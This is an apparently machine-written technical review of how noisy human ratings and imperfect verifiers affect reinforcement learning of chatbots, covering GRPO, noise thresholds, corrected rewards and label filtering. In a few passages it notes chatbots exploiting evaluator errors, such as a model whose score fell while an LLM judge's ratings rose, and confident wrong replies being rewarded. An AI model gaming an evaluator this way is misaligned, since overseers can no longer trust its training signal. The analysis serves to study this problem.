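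This holds as long as e0 and e1 add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1, raters approve correct and wrong replies equally often, and the chatbot learns nothing about correctness. If the sum is above 1, raters approve wrong replies more often than correct ones, and training makes the chatbot worse.

Noise also makes individual steps more erratic. If the baseline in the toy case is the average reward, averaging about 17 steps with perfect ratings brings the standard error down to a tenth of the average step. With the noisy ratings, it takes about 144 steps. More data can make up for independent errors, but it may take a lot more.

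Collecting more ratings does not correct a persistent error. If raters follow a wrong stored answer to the toy question, e0 and e1 are both 1 on that question and the multiplier is −1. The average step is then −0.24α, regardless of the number of ratings.

This difference doesn't show in the overall error rate. If 10 percent of ratings are wrong at random, the multiplier is 0.8 on every question. If 10 percent of the stored answers are wrong and each question has only two possible replies, the multiplier is 1 on 90 percent of questions and −1 on the other 10 percent. The average is still 0.8, but a chatbot that trains for long enough may learn the wrong answers to that 10 percent.

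A reward model can remove the effect of independent errors almost entirely. If it can recognise correct replies and has enough ratings, it will predict 0.90 for them and 0.25 for wrong ones. After GRPO's normalisation, these predictions give exactly the same rewards as 1 and 0. Shen and colleagues observed similarly compressed predictions in reward models for comparisons. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the better reply would win moved towards 0.5 but usually stayed above it.

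### Errors within a group of replies

When GRPO uses raw ratings, it normalises each group with the errors included, so the simple multiplier may not apply. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out a case where it does. With probability p, an error flips every rating in a group, turning each r into 1 − r. This reverses the sign of each normalised reward A and leaves its size alone, so

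expected normalised reward = (1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

In a group of five replies with one correct, the correct reply normally gets +2 and the others get −0.5. A flip reverses these signs, so the correct reply gets −2 and the others get +0.5. If the probability of a flip, p, is 0.2, the correct reply gets 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 2 = 1.2 on average, which is 60 percent of what it would get without flips.

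Someone who misreads a question and then rates all the replies to it could cause an error like this. More often, people misrate single replies, and each mistake also changes the group's average and standard deviation. If every rating in the example has an independent 20 percent chance of flipping, the correct reply's average falls a little further, to about 1.1.

Plesner and colleagues warn against treating 1 − 2p as the speed of learning. GRPO limits how far one batch can move the policy, and the usual optimiser, Adam, rescales each step according to recent ones. Both make the change in the chatbot depend less directly on the average signal.

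### Early experiments with simulated errors

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested which faults in human ratings do the most damage. They trained systems to translate TED talks into English from German and Chinese. Each system first learned from human translations. It then made one pass through about 165,000 sentences, nearly all of which it had already seen, producing one translation of each and receiving one score. The score was based on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, which replaced an expert's rating and was then distorted to imitate these faults.

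One distortion was random scatter. The researchers matched its size to the scatter in real ratings of 7,200 translations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a single worker could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100. Scatter of this size cut the gain from training by about 30 percent. Scatter with a fifth of that variance did no visible harm.

Another distortion imitated harsh or generous raters by raising each score, between 0 and 1, to a power. For most powers, the systems kept at least 90 percent of the gain. This makes sense, because a consistently harsh rater still ranks the translations correctly. The harshest setting turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008, which left little to learn from, and cut the gain on Chinese by 35 percent. Rounding the scores to six or more levels had no effect. With only two levels, the systems still improved by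 at least a point.

The scatter averaged zero, so in theory it should only have slowed learning. The systems probably had no time to recover, since they got only one score per sentence. With clean scores, five passes instead of one raised the gain from 2.8 to 6.7 points for German and from 1.1 to 4.6 for Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the sentence, but they did not simulate such errors.

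Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) studied wrong comparisons in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They cite an estimate that 19 to 37 percent of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. To control the error rate, they used a large reward model to pick the better of two replies, then corrupted some of its choices. They trained a smaller model on these choices with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of replies without reinforcement learning. They measured success by the win rate, the share of prompts on which the large reward model preferred the trained model's reply to the untrained model's.

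Below 30 percent noise, each additional 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The multiplier 1 − 2p may explain this, because going from no noise to 10 percent removes a fifth of the signal, while going from 30 to 40 percent removes half of what is left, and the next 10 points remove the rest. Training still produced a win rate above 50 percent at 45 percent noise, but with random verdicts the win rate fell below 50 percent, so the training did harm.

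Gao and colleagues also compared three ways of producing wrong verdicts: purely random errors, errors that became more likely as the two replies got closer in quality, and random error in the reward model's scores. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same damage. They concluded that the damage depends on the rate of errors rather than their type, but they did not test errors that systematically favour a style or a false belief.

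### A threshold for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise only slows learning or can also change where it ends. They call the multiplier J, so J = 1 − e0 − e1. For a single question, let w be the share of the chatbot's replies that are wrong. With GRPO, large groups and small steps, the simplest version of their theory gives

rate of change of w = −η · (J / σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

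where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If J is positive, w shrinks towards zero however noisy the ratings are. If J is zero, w has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, wrong replies take over. Learning is also slow when w is close to 0 or 1, and it never starts if the chatbot cannot produce a correct reply at all.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight replies to each problem, a program tested each reply, and the researchers flipped each verdict independently at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of 594 other problems on the first attempt. The table gives the averages of five runs after two passes through the training problems.

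| e0 | e1 | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change at J = 0 is as sharp as the theory predicts. A slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning has weaker support. The noisy runs were behind but still improving when training stopped, and nobody has checked whether they would have caught up.

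At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their results for late training, but those results imply the opposite. Once few wrong replies remain, learning should be faster if raters never reject a correct one. The start of training explains the difference better. When 87 percent of replies are wrong, σ is about 0.44 with an e0 of 0.70 and about 0.19 with an e1 of 0.70. By the formula, learning then begins more than twice as fast with the false negatives, because the few approvals all go to correct replies and GRPO gives them extra weight.

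Even in theory, noise can change the final result when training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting point, as most training on human ratings does. The chatbot stops changing when any further gain in reward would be offset by the added penalty. If the penalty is strong, the final improvement is proportional to J/σ, so a weaker signal leaves the chatbot closer to where it began.

### Fresh errors in coding

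Plesner and colleagues got more encouraging results with Qwen3 8B, a newer and larger model in the same family. They used 374 short Python problems for training and 90 for testing, each with three automatic tests. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, or −0.25 if the reply contained no code block. For each group of 16 replies, they flipped all the test results with a fixed probability, deciding afresh each time a problem came up. The scores below use the true test results and are averaged over two checkpoints late in training.

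| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Before training, the model scored 0.487. With up to 20 percent noise, the measured loss in score was less than a point, but the intervals allow for a loss of about three points. The intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so results on other problems could differ more. At 50 percent noise, the runs varied so widely that the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores.

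The experiment was easier to learn from than human ratings would be, for two reasons. The noise did not affect the penalty for a missing code block, and the untrained model often ran out of space before finishing an answer. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning to finish and format replies, for which the training signal remained accurate.

The noise also flipped the results of whole groups of replies together. When the researchers flipped each reply's result separately, at a rate of 10 percent, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group flips and 0.884 for clean training. With another model, GLM4 9B, separate flips lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.835. These comparisons rest on one or two runs with separate flips. But human raters' mistakes are more like separate flips, so the headline figure of 20 percent is probably too optimistic for human ratings.

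Replacing the tests with a small language model as judge did more harm than moderate random flips. The score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's ratings kept rising, which may be a sign of errors that a chatbot can exploit.

### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Some research in 2025 suggested that correct answers hardly mattered. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on supposedly wrong answers. They reported that its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, was within 5 percent of the score from training on correct answers. They argued that training brings out reasoning the model had already learned from text, whatever the reward.

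In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the reference set contained only one. In other cases, the matching program missed an equivalent form. To clean the set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, then used a program and a second model to look for matches, and checked samples by hand. They removed the 16.4 percent of the set that they judged correct, which left 12,769 questions with wrong answers.

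On three groups of mathematics tests, the model trained on this cleaned set scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, so any gain over the untrained model probably came from formatting. When given several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Training with random numbers as the stored answers was worse still and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level.

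The wrong answers were particularly easy to learn because the same model had produced them. It earned 149 percent more reward when training with them than with correct answers, and its replies became less varied. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which the model gets rewards for mistakes it already tends to make.

These results weaken the case that rewards need not be correct, but they don't explain why training with even the truly wrong answers left the model slightly better on single attempts than no training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also be unusual in having a lot of mathematical ability that is easy to bring out.

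As the share of wrong answers rose from 10 to 100 percent, the average loss grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points. With half the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five algorithms that other researchers had proposed as improvements on GRPO, including one that corrects rewards for a known error rate. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct answers.

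Zhu and Kang then studied errors that people had made. The BIRD dataset pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries that should answer them. One researcher proposed corrections to 600 randomly chosen pairs and another checked each correction. They found errors in 372 pairs, or 62 percent. They then trained five open models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected pairs and tested them on a corrected test set. Models trained on the original pairs scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points lower in accuracy. The reward correction did not reliably help here either.

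### How far the results conflict

The table compares the setups behind the headline figures.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Zhu and Kang, databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five larger models |
| Errors | Flipped test results, new each time | Wrong answers from the model itself, fixed | Wrong queries from people, fixed |
| Share wrong | 20% of groups | 100% of questions | 62% of questions |
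| Times each question came up | About 33 | 3 | 10 |
| Loss | About 0.6 points | 8.5 to 10 points | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

Whether the errors changed between passes explains much of the difference. In the coding runs, each problem came up about 33 times, with 16 replies each time, and the errors were redrawn at random on each pass. Verdicts that were wrong on one pass were probably right on the next. In the mathematics training, a problem's wrong answer stayed the same on every pass, so repetition could only reinforce the mistake.

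The error rate also matters. With 10 percent wrong answers, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points lies well within the interval that Plesner and colleagues report for 10 percent noise, so the two results may not conflict at low rates. At 50 percent, whole-group flips did more harm than persistent errors. The flips left no usable signal about which program was correct, and training collapsed. A half-wrong answer set lowered the score by only a few points because the other half was still right on every pass. Persistent errors are worse in that further training cannot correct them, but they are not always more harmful at a given rate.

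The two teams also used different tasks, models and rewards, and neither tried both kinds of error on the same questions. A direct test would train the same model on the same questions with 20 percent of verdicts wrong, once with errors that change on every pass and once with errors that stay fixed.

### Wrong answers the chatbot can produce

The loss on the database questions seems small for a set with 62 percent errors. If each wrong query had reversed every rating, the multiplier would have been 1 − 2 · 0.62 = −0.24, and in Rad and colleagues' experiment even a multiplier of −0.1 led to collapse.

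A wrong stored answer reverses only some ratings. Correct replies are rejected, but wrong replies are approved only if they match the stored answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong answers by whether the model can produce them. If it can't, the answer is called inactive. Every reply then gets 0, and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. If it can, the answer is active. In a group of five replies where one matches the wrong answer, that reply gets +2 and the other four, including any correct ones, get −0.5 each.

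The expected-rating formula extends to this case. Suppose a share ρ of questions have wrong stored answers, and a share s of the wrong replies to those questions match them. Averaged over all questions, e1 is ρ and e0 is ρs, so

multiplier = 1 − ρ(1 + s)

With ρ = 0.62, the multiplier is 0.38 if no replies match the wrong answers and 0.32 if a tenth of the wrong replies do. It is negative only if that share, s, is above about 0.61.

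Yang and colleagues tested the distinction with Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions. For inactive errors, they replaced correct answers with strings the model was very unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers the model gave during training. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics tests.

| Questions with wrong answers | Score with inactive errors | Score with active errors |
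|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model gained more than 11 points with 90 percent inactive errors, even though only 80 questions had correct answers, but it ended below its starting level with 90 percent active errors. The formula predicts a negative multiplier at that rate once s exceeds 0.11, which could easily happen with the model's own answers. Between 30 and 70 percent, the two kinds of error differed little on mathematics, but active errors did more damage on other tests. On three tests of science and general reasoning, the model averaged 49.1 with 50 percent active errors and 57.2 with 50 percent inactive errors.

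Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate at about the same pace on questions with wrong stored answers as on the others. Yang and colleagues attribute this to methods that the model learned on correctly labelled questions and could apply to the rest. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind. When all the answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang similarly saw performance peak about a third of the way through training and then decline. Stopping early may therefore limit the harm from persistent errors, but with independent errors it mostly wastes the chance to average them out.

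### From verifiers to human raters

Most of this evidence comes from automatic verifiers on mathematics or code. Nguyen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues simulated human judgements, and the human errors in BIRD were in the reference queries, not in ratings of replies. The expected-rating formula applies to people as well as programs, provided a rater's error rates depend only on whether the reply is correct. The tolerance figures are much less likely to apply to human ratings.

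One obstacle is the number of ratings needed. A coding run by Plesner and colleagues used about 200,000 scored replies for its 374 problems, which would take people more than 3,300 hours to rate at a minute each. Developers instead collect fewer ratings and reuse them. A careless click is an independent error when someone makes it, but it acts as a persistent one if the developer stores the rating and trains on it repeatedly. A reward model can average out the error only if it has seen enough ratings of similar replies.

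A rater's wrong approval always rewards a mistake that the chatbot has just made and can make again. A wrong stored answer may never have this effect, because the chatbot may never write anything that matches it. Common misconceptions are especially likely to be rewarded, because they appear in the chatbot's training text and raters may believe them too.

Human error rates also vary with the subject and with the style of a reply, and the chatbot can learn to exploit the effect of style. The crowd workers who checked Gemini's sentences were right about 75 percent of the time. If they made both kinds of error equally often, their multiplier was 0.5, well above the threshold. But that average could combine 0.6 on nine tenths of the questions with −0.4 on the remaining tenth, where more training would make the chatbot less accurate. To find those questions, a developer needs enough hidden check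 items in each subject to estimate e0 and e1 separately.

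## Training methods that allow for rating error

A developer who has measured e0 and e1 can use them to adjust the rewards or to change how a reward model learns from the ratings. The alternative is to find the wrong ratings and remove or replace them.

### The corrected reward

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each rating r with

corrected reward = (r − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

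The developer estimates both error rates, for instance from hidden check items, puts every rating through the formula and then trains as usual. With e0 = 0.3 and e1 = 0.1, a "correct" rating becomes 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a "wrong" rating becomes −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. Raters approve 90 percent of correct replies and 30 percent of wrong ones, so the average rewards are

correct replies: 0.9 · (7/6) + 0.1 · (−1/2) = 1.05 − 0.05 = 1

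wrong replies: 0.3 · (7/6) + 0.7 · (−1/2) = 0.35 − 0.35 = 0

These are the averages that perfect ratings would give. Dividing by 0.6 also multiplies the variance of single rewards by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong replies grows from 0.6 to 1, which is the same factor by which the standard deviation grows. The correction therefore removes a bias but adds no information, and the developer still needs as many ratings as before to average out the errors.

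When e0 + e1 is close to 1, the corrected rewards have very high variance. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing raw and corrected rewards, which reduces the variance but restores some of the bias. With an equal mix, wrong replies receive an average reward of 0.15, and the variance is about 1.8 times that of the raw ratings.

A wrong estimate of the error rates also brings bias back. Suppose e0 is 0.3 but the developer believes it is 0.2. Correct replies still average (0.9 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1, but wrong ones average (0.3 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.14. If the developer believes e0 is 0.4, wrong replies average −0.2. For a single question, errors of this size only make the steps smaller or larger. They matter more when the estimate is too low for some kinds of reply and too high for others.

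For graded ratings, the two error rates are replaced by a table of the probability of each rating for each true grade. Inverting this table gives the corrected rewards, but the table cannot be inverted if, for example, raters treat "mostly true" and "true" replies exactly alike.

Wang and colleagues also estimate the table without an answer key. They collect repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation, take the most common one as true and count how often the others differ. Their method resembles the Dawid-Skene method and, like it, misses errors that most ratings share. Chatbots seldom write the same reply twice, so a developer would have to pay several people to rate each reply.

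In tests on five Atari games, the corrected rewards raised PPO's average score by 84.6 percent at an error rate of 10 percent and by 80.8 percent at 30 percent. Chatbots may not gain as much. A game gives rewards at every step, so false positives can reward an agent for prolonging a losing game. A chatbot usually gets one reward per reply, so a constant e0 does much less harm.

### When a correction changes the training

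Subtracting a group's average reward already cancels a constant e0. Suppose two of five replies are rated 1 and three are rated 0. GRPO's normalisation gives the approved replies about +1.22 and the others about −0.82. If the developer corrects the ratings first, the rewards become 1.17 and −0.5, but normalisation again gives +1.22 and −0.82, so the correction has no effect.

If training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction changes the step size. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that this can matter when training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. With a multiplier of 0.6, the penalty acts as if it were 1.67 times as strong. Correcting the reward restores the balance, but so would weakening the penalty by the same factor. For ordinary GRPO, the method also adjusts for how rating errors affect the standard deviation. The method improved accuracy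 by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

Part of that gain may depend on the setup. The experiments left out GRPO's usual limit on how far one batch can move the policy, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. In a short test, restoring the limit raised the score of uncorrected training by about 6 points.

Corrections help more when error rates differ between subjects. If the multiplier is 0.8 for geography and 0.2 for law, and training only subtracts the group average, a correct answer in geography counts four times as much as one in law. Correcting each subject separately makes the two equal on average, but it multiplies the variance of the law ratings by 25, compared with about 1.6 for geography. Better raters for law would therefore probably be a better use of resources.

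Differences between kinds of reply to the same question are more serious, because subtracting the group average leaves them in place. Suppose raters approve 50 percent of wrong replies that sound confident but only 10 percent of wrong replies that sound cautious, and they reject 10 percent of correct replies of either kind. If half of the wrong replies are confident, the overall e0 is 0.3, as before. Applying that single rate to everything gives these average rewards:

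| Wrong replies | Raw rating | Corrected with the overall e0 | Corrected with its own e0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.50 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.10 | −0.33 | 0 |

Training still favours confident replies if it corrects for rating errors using a single overall error rate. Using separate error rates for confident replies and other replies removes this advantage, but only if the developer has thought of confidence as a cause of errors and has enough check items of both kinds.

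### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues (2025) adapted these ideas to language models in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Like the formula above, their backward correction reverses the effect of the errors on the rewards, requires both error rates, and becomes erratic as the multiplier approaches zero.

The forward correction changes how much each verdict counts and needs only e1. A simple pair of weights shows how one rate can be enough. Let a "correct" rating count as +e1 and a "wrong" rating as −(1 − e1). In the example, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9, so the averages are

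correct replies: 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0

wrong replies: 0.3 · 0.1 − 0.7 · 0.9 = −0.6

On average, training then pushes wrong replies down and leaves correct ones alone, and the unknown e0 affects only the strength of the push. These weights are the raw ratings with a baseline of 0.9, so for constant error rates they can't change the direction of the average step either. Gupta and Joshi note that both corrections come after group normalisation, which would cancel them if it came later.

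To estimate e1 during training, the method sends about 10 percent of the replies that a rule-based checker rejects to a small verifier model. The same idea could work with human raters. Suppose raters approve 600 of 1,000 replies, and a specialist re-rates 40 of the 400 rejected ones and finds that 6 were correct. That suggests about 60 of the 400 were correct. If every approval were right, e1 would be 60/660, or 9 percent. Rule-based checkers can come close to approving only correct answers, and the one in Cai and colleagues' test on MATH-500 approved no wrong ones. Human raters do approve wrong replies, so the specialist would have to re-rate some approvals too. Those ratings would also provide an estimate of e0, so the forward correction would lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't need e0.

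In an experiment where the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over rule-based rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both corrections assume that error rates depend only on whether a reply is correct. When Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on wrong answers that depended on the question, it failed even with the true error rates.

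Error rates can also change as the chatbot improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, outside reinforcement learning, of a verifier that had no reference answers. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent, which means e0 rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A correction based on the old rate would be badly wrong, so developers need new check items from the chatbot's recent replies.

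### An estimated error rate for computer-use agents

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested the corrected reward on AI agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Because nobody could write a program to check every task, a vision-language model labeled each attempt a success or failure based on the final screenshot.

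The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to measure the evaluator's mistakes. They labelled each outcome on these tasks as a success or failure, estimated e0 and e1 separately for each operating system, and used these rates to correct the rewards on the remaining tasks. They trained the agents with PPO, using either one model for all three systems or a separate model for each. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed on three outside tests.

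| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| One model, raw rewards | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 29.9 |
| One model, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 31.5 |
| Separate models, raw rewards | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 30.8 |
| Separate models, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 | 35.9 |

The corrected rewards did better in every comparison, by an average of 1.6 points for the single model that had to learn all three operating systems and 5.1 points for the separate models. If the correction helps by allowing for differences between operating systems, the single model should have gained more. Each separate model had only one pair of error rates, so the correction was a constant rescaling, which Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge should make no difference on average. The rescaling may have helped PPO in other ways, for instance by changing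 the size of the steps. Chance could also explain the pattern, because Sumyk and Kosovan report only one success rate for each setup.

They recommend estimating error rates separately for each type of task or application. When the multiplier is small or there are few check items, they suggest capping extreme rewards or pulling the estimates towards typical values.

### Comparisons with a flip probability

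Comparisons need a different correction. The usual reward model for them, described earlier, is called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B as σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is A's score minus B's score.

To allow for mistakes, suppose a share η of the recorded preferences are the reverse of what a careful rater would have chosen. Then

P(the record favours A) = (1 − η) · σ(Δ) + η · σ(−Δ)

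With a score gap of Δ = 2 and a flip rate of η = 0.2, the probability that A wins is 0.73 instead of 0.88, and it can't exceed 0.8 however much better A is. If A wins 80 percent of the time, an ordinary reward model fits a score gap of about 1.4. The flip-aware model can fit a much larger gap to the same data, because rating errors could account for all of A's losses.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, turned this model into a training loss:

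loss = −log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = η / (1 − η)

If η is 0, this is the ordinary loss. The two losses differ most on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the recorded preference. At Δ = −4, the ordinary loss pulls the scores towards the recorded preference with a strength of 0.98, compared with 0.05 for the new loss with η = 0.2. A stray rating mistake therefore has little influence, but if the reward model has learned something false, so do ratings that contradict it.

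The researchers applied the loss to reward models and to DPO, which trains a chatbot directly on comparisons. They used two small models and two datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, and reversed an additional 0, 20 or 40 percent of the preferences. GPT-5 then judged how often the resulting replies beat those the chatbot wrote before this training. For the reward models, the chatbot wrote 20 replies and the reward model picked one. The table averages the win rates over both models and both datasets.

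| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Flip-aware reward model | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Dr.DPO, an earlier robust method | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| Flip-aware DPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Adding flips lowered flip-aware DPO's scores less than ordinary DPO's. But Dr.DPO achieved most of the same improvement over ordinary DPO, with averages within about one to two points of flip-aware DPO's. With 40 percent flips, Dr.DPO was clearly better on summaries for one of the models, at 82.9 percent to 77.2 percent. Flip-aware DPO also gained nearly 10 points with no added flips. This may be because it handles mistakes already in the original data, but the loss may also help for other reasons. The added flips were random, and a win meant that GPT-5 preferred a reply,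 not that the reply was correct.

A developer rarely knows η exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm, but their proof assumes that careful raters would always choose the same reply. On questions where informed people disagree, an overestimate can turn a moderate preference into near certainty. Suppose careful raters are split 70 to 30 and nobody makes a mistake. Setting η to 0.2 gives an estimate that (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83 percent, prefer the more popular reply. If the split is 80 to 20, the estimate rises to 100 percent.

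### Reliability that varies with the question

A single error rate per rater conceals differences in the rater's accuracy across subjects. Suppose a biologist judges 95 percent of biology replies correctly but only 60 percent of law replies. With equal numbers of each, the biologist's overall accuracy is 77.5 percent. If two colleagues with 75 percent accuracy disagree with the biologist about a biology reply, log-odds weights based on overall accuracy favour the colleagues by 2.20 to 1.24. Using the biologist's 95 percent accuracy in biology instead favours the biologist by 2.94 to 2.20.

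Separate rates for each subject take a lot of data. Twenty raters and ten subjects make 200 combinations, so checking each with 50 correct and 50 wrong replies would require 20,000 ratings. To save effort, a developer can combine each rater's record with the group's average. If a rater makes 3 mistakes on 10 law items, the group's error rate is 15 percent, and the developer gives the group average the weight of 20 items, the estimate is

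(3 + 0.15 · 20) / (10 + 20) = 0.20

As the rater checks more items, the rater's own record counts for more.

Another approach, common in exam scoring, gives each rater i a skill s and each question q a difficulty d:

P(rater i is right about question q) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − d_q))

A rater with skill 2 is right 82 percent of the time at difficulty 0.5 but 27 percent at difficulty 3. Accuracy below 50 percent is realistic for trick questions and questions about common misconceptions. But ratings alone can't show which questions these are, so the model also needs some questions with known answers. The model treats a biologist and a lawyer with the same skill as interchangeable.

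A verifier's error rate can depend heavily on how difficult the problem is. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49 percent of correct replies to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of correct replies to the easiest quarter. An average e1 would be far from the true rate for both groups.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* that a reward model's reliability depends on the score it gives. They therefore filter out replies with less reliable scores during training.

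### Filtering suspect labels

A developer can also look for the individual ratings that are wrong, rather than adjusting for an error rate. A common method trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeats this until every reply has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Suppose replies labelled "wrong" have an average predicted probability of 0.7 of being wrong. A reply labelled "correct" is then suspect if its own probability of being wrong is above that average, at 0.75 for example. The developer can remove the label, reverse it or have someone check it.

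In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Type of label | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Score | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Score | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Comparison | 321,600 | 39.0% |
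| SHP | Comparison | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. The estimate that 39 percent of its labels are suspect comes from this table.

Pan and colleagues also propose a way to filter during training. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's current predictions for replies that are similar in meaning. It matches labels to predictions in the way that gives the lowest total penalty, where a match has a higher penalty if the replies differ in meaning or if the label and prediction disagree. It has to match only a set share of the labels, such as 80 percent if the developer expects 20 percent to be wrong. The labels that are hardest to match have no influence on that training step.

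In the main test, the researchers reversed 20 percent of the training labels in the three datasets with scores or severity levels, then measured the reward model's mean squared error on unaltered test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Correction for known types of flip | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best earlier method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
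| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Filtering worked much better here than the simple correction, but only slightly better than the best earlier method. The researchers then used the reward models to train chatbots for safety. For Qwen2.5-7B, 74.5 percent of replies to one set of harmful requests were safe with SelectiveRM, compared with 72.7 percent with ordinary training.

The method assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar replies. This works for scattered mistakes but can make the data worse when raters share a misconception. If eight of ten raters approve replies claiming that people use only 10 percent of their brains, the filter would treat the two accurate rejections as errors and remove them, leaving only labels that approve the false claim.

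### Why a flagged label may be right

A detector flags a label when it differs from a model's prediction, but the prediction may be wrong instead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the detector flags 80 percent of the wrong labels and 15 percent of the right ones. It flags 80 wrong labels and 135 right ones, so only 37 percent of the flagged labels are wrong.

| What the developer does | Labels left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
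|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Drops the flagged labels | 785 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Reverses the flagged labels | 1,000 | 155 | 15.5% |
| Has a 95 percent accurate specialist re-rate them | 1,000 | About 31 | 3.1% |

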